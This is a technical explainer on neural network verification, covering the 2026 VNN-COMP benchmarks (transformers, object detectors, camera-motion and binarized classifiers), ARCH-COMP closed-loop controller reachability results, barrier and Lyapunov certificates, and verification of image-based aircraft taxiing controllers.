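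α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. The toolbox n2v reported 20 proofs, some of which may be statistical, because it also has a probabilistic mode. No tool found a counterexample. On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the instances without a known counterexample, against 61.5% here, although the larger ResNet has 50 times as many parameters. The benchmarks differ in other ways, such as how the networks were trained, but transformers do seem to be harder for their size.

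### Why attention is hard to bound

Attention works in three steps. The layer first computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token, using fixed weights. It then scores each pair of tokens and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, an operation called softmax. Finally, it outputs a weighted average of the values:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

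z_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. In an ordinary layer, a verifier multiplies uncertain quantities by known weights, which it can do without losing precision by using linear bounds. To compute the score s_ij, it must multiply a query by a key, and both are uncertain because they depend on the image. The same is true of w_ij and v_j in the products w_ij v_j.

Suppose one input t varies from 0 to 1, with q = t and k = 1 − t. The product qk has a maximum of 0.25, at t = 0.5. A verifier has to prove that qk never exceeds 0.3.

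Interval arithmetic puts q and k each between 0 and 1, so the product could be as large as 1, and the proof fails. Linear bounds do better. Since neither factor is negative or greater than 1, the product is at most q and also at most k, so any mixture of the two limits is valid:

qk ≤ λq + (1 − λ)k, for any λ between 0 and 1

With λ = 1/2 the right-hand side is (t + 1 − t)/2, which is 0.5 for every t. That halves the limit but still doesn't prove the property. The verifier can now split the range at t = 0.5. On the left half, q is at most 0.5 and k is at least 0.5, so (0.5 − q)(k − 0.5) is never negative. Multiplying this out gives

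qk ≤ 0.5q + 0.5k − 0.25

and because q + k = 1, the limit is exactly 0.25. The right half works the same way with q and k swapped, which completes the proof.

Splitting helps less with products than with ReLU neurons, because a product stays curved however small the pieces are. If the two factors have ranges of width a and b, the best linear bounds can be off by ab/4 in the middle, so halving both ranges divides the error by four but does not remove it. Each attention score also adds up many such products.

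This is why researchers work on the linear bounds themselves. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds for the inner products in attention, with adjustable parameters like λ in the example.

Softmax adds a different kind of error. If two scores s_1 and s_2 can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the first weight, 1/(1 + exp(s_2 − s_1)), ranges from 0.12 to 0.88, and so does the second. A verifier that keeps only these ranges loses the constraint that the weights add up to 1. When both values being averaged are 1, the true average is always 1, but the ranges allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76.

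The proposers removed one source of error by changing the architecture. Standard vision transformers use layer normalization, which divides each token by a measure of its own spread, so the verifier has to bound a division by an uncertain number. The benchmark's models instead use batch normalization, which after training only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so a verifier can treat it like any other linear layer. To get a proof for a standard transformer, a company would have to retrain it with this change or use a verifier that can bound the division.

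### ACT's 200 reported proofs

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, took first place on this benchmark by reporting all 200 transformer instances as proved. There is good reason to doubt that all of these proofs are valid. ACT proved 35 instances on the CIFAR-100 ResNets, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it solved nothing on VGG-16, so a lead of 77 proofs on transformers would be surprising.

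ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Seven came from a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, where 64 of the 72 properties are true and 8 are false. ACT solved all the true ones and found one valid counterexample, so the seven penalties must have been for false properties. For each one, ACT either reported the property as proved or submitted a counterexample that failed the organisers' check.

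As a safeguard, ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network. This can detect a bound that a sample violates, but not one that is wrong only at inputs that were not sampled.

The competition cannot settle the matter. It penalises a reported proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the proposers removed every image on which their attack succeeded, so a program that answered "unsat" to every question would also have scored 200 out of 200. The proposers acknowledge that this version of the benchmark may miss unsound verifiers. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, but its 2026 edition has no transformers, and ACT did not enter it.

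ACT's answers may well be correct, since the attack with 1,000 restarts found no counterexample to any of the 200 properties. But those answers are not proofs, so the 77 instances that α,β-CROWN left open are best treated as undecided.

Benchmarks that contain false properties can reveal errors in the tools' results. The networks in the cGAN benchmark, some of them vision transformers, generate a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimate the distance from the image. Only the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings vary. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 instances and falsified 12. SobolBox, which only tests sampled inputs, reported 9 proofs and 10 counterexamples and received two penalties, both on properties that other tools had shown to be false.

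### Object detectors

An object detector locates and classifies the objects in an image. YOLOv2, which Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi published in 2016, divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell. With 20 object classes, each box has 25 numbers: four for its position and size, one for confidence and one for each class.

The competition's YOLO benchmark keeps this output, 21,125 numbers describing 845 boxes, but the proposers replaced the main body of the network with a much smaller one. They also shrank the input from YOLOv2's usual 416 by 416 pixels to 52 by 52, a 64-fold reduction in pixels. They trained the detector on attacked images, with a penalty on the size of the weights that tends to push many of them to zero.

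The competition report gives no usable parameter count for this network. Its overview lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varying inputs, but the benchmark has only one network, which takes 8,112 input values. Ladner and colleagues probably copied most of the row by mistake from the one for NN4Sys, which lists 33,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. The 37 million should therefore not count as evidence that tools can verify a detector of that size.

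The specification is fairly lenient. It holds if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence. It allows the detector to report objects that are not there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. It also applies to the raw output, before the detector would normally discard overlapping boxes.

α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, PyRAT 50 and SuperSimple 8. The average limit was five minutes per instance. As with the transformers, no tool found a counterexample, so no instance could have exposed an unsound proof. But α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT use different code and got nearly the same number, which is some reassurance.

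CCTSDB is a second detector benchmark, named after a Chinese dataset of traffic signs. Its networks have about 100,000 parameters and contain max pooling, but the specifications let only two inputs vary. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each solved all 39 instances, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Because the tools had only two inputs to split, this result shows little about detectors whose whole image may change. More than two thirds of the properties were false, so these detectors are easy to fool.

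### Camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre

MetaRoom tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, which is more realistic than changing every pixel independently. Hanjiang Hu of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues started from dense 3D scans of indoor objects, from which a program can compute the image at any camera position. The classifiers sort the objects into 20 classes. They have four or six convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and up to 7.4 million parameters, about twice as many as the ResNets for CIFAR-100.

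The camera movements are tiny. The proposers give as examples a shift of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) along the camera's line of sight and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. An indoor robot moving at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds. If the camera sees about 60 degrees across its 56 columns of pixels, the rotation moves the picture by about a four-thousandth of a pixel.

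One reason the movements are so small is how the specification describes them. The images from a camera moving in one direction form a curve through the space of all images. The specification replaces that curve with a box, in which each of the 5,376 input values can vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement. Nearly all the images in the box are ones that no camera position would produce, and the box grows quickly with the distance moved. A proof for the whole box covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never take.

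α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, each proved 93 of the 100 instances and found 6 counterexamples. PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and n2v each solved at least 96. Even CORA, which found no counterexamples, proved 90. Results this good on networks with millions of parameters probably owe a lot to the size of the movements. When the camera moves by a tiny fraction of a pixel, most pixel values hardly change, so few neurons are likely to be unstable.

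A more direct approach would make the camera position the network's only varying input and compute the image inside the network. That would remove the impossible images, but the verifier would have to bound the image computation, where a pixel's colour can jump as one object passes in front of another.

### Networks with counterexamples and no proofs

On three of the benchmarks in the table above, no tool reported a proof. For two of them, this is because none of the properties were true.

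The Collins Aerospace network has the most realistic input in the competition. Its 1.2 million varying inputs match a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels (1,228,800 values), a common input size for deployed detectors. The network has 1.8 million parameters and is probably close to YOLOv5n, a small public detector that takes images of the same size and has about 1.9 million parameters. There were six instances, with an average time limit of an hour each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v found counterexamples for all six, and NNV found them for two.

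Finding a counterexample on such a network takes much less computing than a proof would. A search repeatedly runs the network and follows the slope of its output, as training does, and training works on networks of any size. The memory problem that proofs have on VGG-16 is worse here. With 1.2 million varying inputs, the linear bound for one neuron takes 4.9 MB, so a card with 24 GB of memory holds fewer than 5,000 bounds, and detectors of this kind have millions of neurons. A true property on this network would therefore be a much harder test, and the 2026 benchmark did not include one.

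The scores do not reflect this difference. α,β-CROWN received the full 100 benchmark points for six counterexamples on the Collins Aerospace network but only 61.5 for 123 transformer proofs, because the organisers scaled the transformer scores to ACT's 200.

The smart-turn multimodal benchmark had 50 instances on one network. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck falsified all 50, and no other tool solved any. The benchmark is probably named after Smart Turn, an open-source model that voice assistants use to judge whether a speaker has finished talking. Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of this benchmark, CCTSDB or the Collins Aerospace network when they published their report.

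The binarized traffic-sign classifiers are different, because some of their properties may be true. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained three networks to recognise 43 types of German road sign. Nearly all the weights are −1 or +1, and each of these takes one bit. The largest network has 1,775,264 parameters but fits in about 0.23 MB, small enough for cheap hardware in a car. It correctly classifies 96.45% of the German test images and 88.17% of images from a Belgian dataset.

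| Input image | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 1,775,264 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 905,120 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 1,005,584 | 81.54% |

These networks save memory but are harder to verify because they use the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number and +1 for a positive one, instead of ReLU. When a neuron's input moves slightly past zero, a ReLU output changes slightly, but a sign output jumps by 2. A verifier has to allow for the whole jump in every neuron whose input might cross zero, and the errors add up over the layers. Searching for counterexamples is also harder because the function is flat on both sides of the jump, so the search has no slope to follow.

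The specifications allow changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, with three images per network. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any of the other nine within the limit of eight minutes per instance. The number of instances that allow only one step is also nine. These are the most likely to be true, but the totals don't confirm that they are the ones left open.

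### Language models

Language models are transformers too, but the competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, requires proofs only about small classifiers that process a language model's output. The proposers used Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained two classifiers on the result. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. Each has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 4,200 parameters.

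The proposers built each specification by rewriting a sentence in several ways that keep its meaning, from changed letters to full paraphrases by another language model. Sentence-BERT turned these versions into lists of numbers, and the proposers drew the smallest box around them. The classifier has to give the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, in at most 20 seconds each. A proof does not cover paraphrases that Sentence-BERT places outside the box.

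Verifying the transformer itself requires bounds that survive many layers of attention, and several research groups use zonotopes for this. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as the set of all points

c + β_1 g_1 + β_2 g_2 + … + β_q g_q, with each β_j between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g_j, called generators, give the directions in which the set extends. Different quantities in the network can share the same β, which records that they vary together. In the product example above, set t = 0.5 + 0.5β. Then q = 0.5 + 0.5β, k = 0.5 − 0.5β, and

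qk = 0.25 − 0.25β²

Since β² lies between 0 and 1, the product lies between 0 and 0.25, which is exact and needed no splitting.

A zonotope allows only plain multiples of β, so the verifier replaces β² with 0.5 + 0.5γ, where γ is a new symbol between −1 and 1. This loses the dependence of γ on β and adds a generator that the verifier must carry through the rest of the network. The smallest version of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and in each head every token attends to itself and all earlier tokens. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore produces 75.6 million attention scores. Storing a new generator for each score would take far too much memory, so a verifier has to merge generators and accept looser bounds.

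*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how CORA passes zonotopes through language models. CORA computes the effect of linear layers on a zonotope exactly. When a non-linear function is applied to each number separately, CORA approximates the function with a straight line and adds an interval that covers the error. Duong and two colleagues from George Mason University, where NeuralSAT was developed, posted *ZonoGPT* in September 2026. Its title describes it as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a type of set that a verifier uses for its bounds.

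The largest transformer with reported certificates among these examples is the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The certified property is that the model's most likely next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input text. These changes do not swap one word for another.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the paper calls it intractable to compute how every token's score responds to the change. The method therefore checks the leading candidates closely and rules out the rest with a cruder bound based on how fast any score can change. In one set of 50 samples, the certificates agreed with an attack-based test on 25. The other 25 passed the close check and failed only because the cruder bound was too loose.

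The permitted changes are very small. According to the paper, the most immediate way to handle larger ones is to tighten the limit on how fast the scores can change.

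## Neural controllers verified together with the system they steer

A network that flies a drone makes ten decisions a second, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. Proofs about single decisions, the kind used to verify classifiers, therefore do not establish where the drone ends up, so researchers also verify the closed loop, meaning the network together with the system it steers. The networks in this work are far smaller than typical image classifiers. The largest controller in the 2026 ARCH-COMP AINNCS competition has about 67,600 parameters, roughly 1/2,000 as many as VGG-16.

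### One control period at a time

In these benchmarks, the network reads the state of the system (positions, speeds, angles) at fixed intervals and returns a command, such as a torque. The command stays constant until the next reading, while the system moves according to its differential equations. Engineers call the moving system the plant. A reachability tool tries to enclose every state that the plant could reach from a given set of starting states, in five steps:

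1. Enclose all possible states at the start of a control period in a set with a simple description, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's command over that set, with the same bound propagation that an ordinary verifier uses.
3. Propagate the physics for one control period, allowing any command within those bounds. This encloses the states along the way as well as those at the end.
4. Check all of these states against the specification.
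5. Take the end states as the new starting set and go back to step 2.

The tool proves the system safe up to the time horizon if no enclosure touches an unsafe state before then. When an enclosure does touch one, the system may still be safe, because the enclosure can include states the system never reaches.

A small example shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose the state is a single number x, and each period adds the command u to it. The network computes

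u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

which equals −0.5x, so every period halves x. Let x start anywhere between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts each ReLU between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The enclosure has grown by half although the true range has shrunk by half. The calculation allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a command that pushes x further out, and the network never gives that command when x is positive.

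Linear bounds capture most of how the command u depends on the state x. With slope α = 1/2 for both neurons, they place u within 0.25 of −0.5x, so x + u lies within 0.25 of 0.5x.

| Method | Range of x after one period | After ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Linear bounds | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.5 | ±58 |

Much slower growth can also make a proof fail if there are enough periods. An enclosure that widens by 10% per period reaches about 117 times its original width after 50 periods. At 1% per period, it reaches only about 1.6 times its original width after 50 periods, but about 145 times after 500.

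One way tools limit this growth is to describe the sets more precisely than a box can. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models, which write each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error interval, so the command and the state can cancel as they do in the example. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can keep terms such as β² that a plain zonotope replaces with a new symbol.

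The other way is to split the starting set and run the whole analysis on each piece. If the enclosure grows 10% per period, halving its starting width adds about seven periods before it reaches the same size. If six starting values are uncertain, halving all their ranges takes 64 runs instead of one. Splitting can add more periods than this when it also slows the growth. In the example, cutting the range at x = 0 makes both neurons stable, so the linear bounds become exact.

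### The 2026 results

Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs, 12, and the most outputs, six. The organisers do not list parameter counts, but the counts for most benchmarks can be calculated from the layer sizes.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Parameters | Inputs | Control periods | Outcome on the full starting set |
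|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 20 | 1,821 | 5 | 50 | Proved by four tools |
| Cart on a spring (TORA), ReLU | 3 of 100 | 20,801 | 4 | 20 | Proved by three |
| TORA, two smooth controllers | 3 of 20 | 961 each | 4 | 10 | Proved by four |
| Unicycle car | 1 of 500 | 3,502 | 4 | 50 | Proved by three |
| Aircraft avoidance (VerticalCAS) | 5 of 20, nine networks | 17,541 in all | 3 | 10 | 3 instances proved, 5 falsified |
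| Attitude control | 3 of 64 | 8,963 | 6 | 30 | Proved by three |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 | 9,347 | 12 | 50 | Proved by two |
| Navigation, two controllers | 2 of 64 | 4,610 each | 4 | 30 | Standard proved by two, robust by four |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 67,586 | 4 | 40 | Unsolved |
| Single pendulum | Not given | Not given | 2 | 20 | Proved by three |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | Not given | Not given | 4 | 20 | One proved by two, one falsified by three |
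| Airplane | Not given | Not given | 12 | 20 | Falsified by three |
| Cart-pole | Not given | Not given | 5 | 500 | Unsolved |

The 12 benchmarks make 23 instances when each controller and starting condition is counted separately. For the full starting set, 14 instances were proved by at least one tool and seven were falsified, leaving only docking and the cart-pole unresolved.

Falsifying is again the cheaper task. CORA simulates random runs first and, if one breaks the specification, encloses that single run rigorously, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors of its own. JuliaReach falsified one double-pendulum controller in 0.4 seconds by starting from a corner of the starting set. Its proof for the other controller took 825 seconds and 72 subsets. (The falsified controller has the label "more robust", but it also has a tighter specification, so the two results don't show which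 controller is better.)

The proofs hold for a mathematical model of the plant. Only the unicycle model includes a disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration, so none of these proofs covers a gust of wind or a worn brake. VerticalCAS tells a pilot how to climb or descend, and its full specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response. The tools instead analyzed either a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

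Even the timing of the controller can decide the result. Under immrax's assumption of continuous control, the single pendulum fails its specification. A simulation from the upper corner of the starting set does not enter the required range within half a second. With a new command every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved the same property for the same network. (The results table also lists attitude control as falsified by immrax, while the text beside it describes the benchmark as verified. The organisers count it among the cases where continuous control changes the outcome.)

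### The quadrotor

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller reads all of them every 0.1 seconds. Each of the three position and three velocity coordinates starts anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4. The quadrotor has to bring its altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, over a five-second horizon.

CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 subsets and took 3,466 seconds. Some of that difference may come from the hardware, because CROWN-Reach can compute its network bounds on a graphics card and the competition server's specification lists only a 64-core processor.

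JuliaReach could not prove the property from the full starting set of ±0.4, but it proved it from a set of ±0.004 in about ten seconds. The smaller set is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so covering the original would take 10^12 such pieces, or about 300,000 years at ten seconds each in sequence. Larger pieces might work too, but the number of pieces grows so fast with the number of uncertain starting values that a tool cannot rely on splitting alone to make up for loose bounds.

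In the report by Manzanas Lopez et al. (2023), CORA took 358 seconds on this benchmark. It could not complete the proof with linear approximations for all neurons, but succeeded after refining them. The network has only 9,347 parameters, so memory was hardly the obstacle.

### Two navigation controllers of the same size

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers that each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and differ only in their training. A simplified robot starts in a square 0.2 wide, must avoid an obstacle, and must be in a goal region after six seconds. The developers trained one controller with standard reinforcement learning. They trained the other by updating its weights on whole sets of states instead of single points, a method related to the certified training used for image classifiers.

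| Tool | Standard controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 subsets | 22 s, 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | 33 s, 225 subsets |

CORA was 181 times faster on the robust controller, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster. The controllers have identical architectures, so parameter count can't explain the difference. The likely cause is that a network trained on sets gives similar commands for similar states, so the enclosure of its commands stays narrow and the next period starts from a smaller set.

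The benchmark has one controller of each kind, so the speed-up could differ for another pair. But for a company that can retrain its controller, training probably matters more than a modest cut in the number of neurons.

### Why spacecraft docking stays unsolved

The docking controller steers a small spacecraft towards another one. It has two layers of 256 neurons and 67,586 parameters, not counting the fixed layers that rescale its inputs and outputs. The specification limits the speed according to the distance, for 40 seconds:

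speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Along each of two axes, the spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres away with a speed of up to 0.28 metres per second. It stays within the limit in simulations, but no tool has proved that it does so for the full starting set.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, and describe the physics and the controller as comparatively simple. That explanation looks incomplete, because JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear condition when the starting speeds were at most 0.14 along each axis. CORA's developers say instead that their enclosure "explodes over time" although the simulated runs look stable.

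The starting values suggest how the two accounts are connected. In the worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403, so the property holds with a margin of 0.007, less than 2%. An enclosure only that much too wide breaks the proof in the first seconds. Halving the starting speeds raises the margin in that corner to 0.205, about 28 times larger.

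The size of the network could still play a part. Its neurons use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with no straight segments, so none of them becomes exactly linear the way a stable ReLU neuron does. The competition has no smaller docking controller for comparison, so nobody can separate the effect of 512 neurons from the effect of a thin margin.

The cart-pole is hard to verify because the controller acts many times and the final tolerance is tight. The controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. At the end, the pole and the cart must be within 0.001 of their targets. CORA proved this only for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the original volume.

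### Controller sizes since 2019

The largest controller is the same size as in the first report in the series, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), though much else has changed since then. That report and the 2026 report both give limits of a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 5 | 12 |
| Tools | 3 | 4 |
| Most controller inputs | 5 | 12 |
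| Most controller outputs | 2 | 6 |
| Largest controller | 61,601 parameters | 67,586 parameters |
| Largest controller with a proof | 61,601 parameters | 20,801 parameters |

(The parameter counts cover controllers whose layer sizes the reports give.)

The last row looks like a step backwards because of which benchmarks the organisers kept. In 2019 the tool Sherlock verified a controller with layers of 300 and 200 neurons in 41 seconds. The benchmark had three state variables and lasted only four control periods, and the 2026 set no longer includes it. The designers of the cruise control benchmark also built controllers with seven and ten hidden layers in 2019, but the competition still uses the one with five.

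Sherlock's timings break the work down into network and physics. On the unicycle, the network took 1.8% of 329 seconds and the physics took 97.3%. On the 61,601-parameter controller, the network took 95.7%. Dividing by the number of control periods gives the time per network evaluation:

| Controller parameters | Control periods | Network time per period |
|---|---|---|
| 3,502 | 50 | 0.12 s |
| 20,801 | 20 | 0.85 s |
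| 61,601 | 4 | 9.8 s |

The time grew about 80-fold while the number of parameters grew 18-fold, but these are only three data points from one old tool, Sherlock, on three different plants. Sherlock solved an optimisation problem for each network, whereas modern tools pass bounds through the network, which should scale much better. CROWN-Reach's developers say their network analysis can handle very large networks, while the Taylor models for the physics run on ordinary processors. The competition has not tested this claim on a large controller.

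The list of benchmarks grew steadily at first, from ten in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, to 12 in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, which added navigation and the cart-pole. Five tools took part in 2024. One of them, GoTube, verified the cart-pole from the full starting set, but its guarantee is statistical, with 90% confidence, and no tool with a sound method matched this result.

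The organisers have reused the 12 benchmarks every year since. According to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), the returning tools verified one more instance in 2025 than in 2024. The tools that returned in 2026 verified no more than they had in 2025. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach each have the same verdict on every instance in both years, and NNV did not return.

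Running times have improved more than verdicts. Sherlock needed 329 seconds for the unicycle on a laptop-class processor in 2019, and three tools now need between 7 and 11 seconds on the competition's server. JuliaReach is the easiest tool to follow over several years (times in seconds):

| JuliaReach proof | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 1,500 | 184 | 232 | 66 |
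| Unicycle car | 61 | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Falsified under a tighter specification | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| Navigation, robust controller | Not yet in the competition | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Part of the speedup in 2026 reverses an earlier slowdown. Updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, so the developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries. The double-pendulum proof ran 2.9 times faster in 2026 than in 2025, but only 1.8 times faster than in 2024.

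Networks of this size can be realistic for controllers that read a list of state variables. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich beat human champions with Swift, a racing drone whose control network has 31 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons and four outputs. That is about 21,000 parameters, almost the same as the ReLU controller for TORA. The harder parts for a verifier would be the 31 inputs, the aerodynamics of a fast drone, the length of a race and the separate camera network that finds the gates.

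### Certificates that hold for all time

Every proof in the competition covers a limited time horizon, between 0.4 and 40 seconds. Extending a proof by reachability requires computing more control periods, and the enclosures of the reachable states grow wider. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted in 2019 that a different kind of argument could remove this time limit, but that no tool in the competition used it.

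For the toy controller, linear bounds prove that if x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.75 and 0.75 one period later. That range is inside the starting range, so the same proof applies to each later period, and x stays between −1 and 1 at every reading.

A barrier certificate generalises this to sets of any shape. It is a function B of the state with three properties, where x′ is the state one control period after x:

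- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0

If all three hold, the system never gets from a starting state to an unsafe one, at least at the moments when the controller reads the state. A Lyapunov function V also proves that the system settles at its target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and V(x′) < V(x) for every state x in the region {V ≤ c} except the target. A system that starts in the region therefore stays there, and V falls towards zero.

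For the toy controller, V(x) = |x| works as a certificate because |x′| is half of |x|. This V is the first toy network from the beginning, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose a verifier uses intervals to check that V decreases on a box from a to b, with a above zero. V(x′) is at most b/2 and V(x) is at least a, so the check succeeds if b is less than 2a. Seven boxes on each side of zero cover all states with |x| from 0.01 to 1. Each halving of the gap around zero takes another box on each side, and no finite number of boxes reaches zero. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small region around the target, where the decrease is too small to prove, and handle it with a separate argument.

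Researchers often use neural networks for the barrier function B or Lyapunov function V and train them together with the controller. The verifier then has to bound V(x′) − V(x), where x′ is the state one control period after x. This expression contains the controller, one period of physics and two copies of the certificate. Errors cannot compound over 50 periods because the expression covers only one. However, the proof must cover the whole region in which the certificate applies instead of a small starting set, which takes much more computation when there are many state variables.

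In two VNN-COMP benchmarks, the controller is verified together with the system it steers. One of them, LSNC (Lyapunov-stable neural control), builds on 2024 work by Lujie Yang of MIT and colleagues, who trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together and then verified them with bound propagation and branch and bound. Their examples include a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, which has six state variables instead of 12. In some examples the controller receives only part of the state, and a second network estimates the rest. A proof shows that the system returns to its target from every state in the verified region, without a time limit. The controllers are much smaller than the docking network.

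The cersyve benchmark comes from work by Yujie Yang of Tsinghua University and colleagues on nine standard control tasks. Their network assigns each state a value, and the sign of that value indicates whether the controller can stay safe indefinitely from that state. The verifier has to show that every state marked safe meets the safety constraints and that the next state is also marked safe, which is another form of the barrier conditions.

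Ladner and colleagues explain that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, could not express a property that applies the same network more than once, as the decrease condition does with V. Proposers had to combine both uses of V and the physics into one network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear operations in one specification.

A controller may be safe even if the verifier finds a counterexample to its certificate, because a different certificate may work for the same controller. Training methods therefore add the counterexamples to the training data and try again. A proof depends only on the final networks and the model of the physics, however many certificates failed before it.

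## Camera and LiDAR networks verified inside a control loop

A controller that reads camera images is harder to specify than one that reads state variables. A specification for a pendulum can give a range for each variable, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway. An image also gives the network hundreds or thousands of inputs, compared with two for the pendulum. Researchers get around both problems by replacing the sensor with a model that a verifier can analyse, such as a trained network that generates the images or a set of geometric equations. The proof then holds for the model of the sensor, and applies to the real system only as far as the two agree.

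### Taxiing an aircraft on generated images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked this out for an aircraft that steers itself down a runway. (Sydney Katz led this study; the Katz of the Reluplex proof is Guy Katz.) A camera on the wing of a Cessna films the runway while the aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second. The software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a small network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

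φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

To replace the camera, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator that draws pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones are trained against each other. The generator takes four numbers, which are p, θ and two extra inputs called latents. The latents should account for whatever else differs between two pictures taken at the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Feeding the generator's picture into the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

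They first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a plain network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate it, because most verifiers at the time accepted only plain ReLU networks. The imitation has about 232,000 parameters. The network that combines it with the controller has fewer, about 203,000, probably because the imitation's last layer and the controller's first layer are both linear and can be multiplied into one smaller matrix. If so, the image never appears in the network that the verifier checks.

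The closed-loop analysis divides the states into 16,384 cells (128 × 128), each 17 centimetres by about half a degree. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over every image the generator can produce there, and the equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line and stays there. The analysis is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, and in many of those cells the aircraft probably has no room to turn.

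### Putting several control steps into one network

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the looseness of this method to two causes. Within a step, the analysis pairs every state in a cell with every command possible in that cell, the same mistake that made the enclosure grow for the toy controller u = −0.5x. Between steps, it rounds the result outwards to whole cells.

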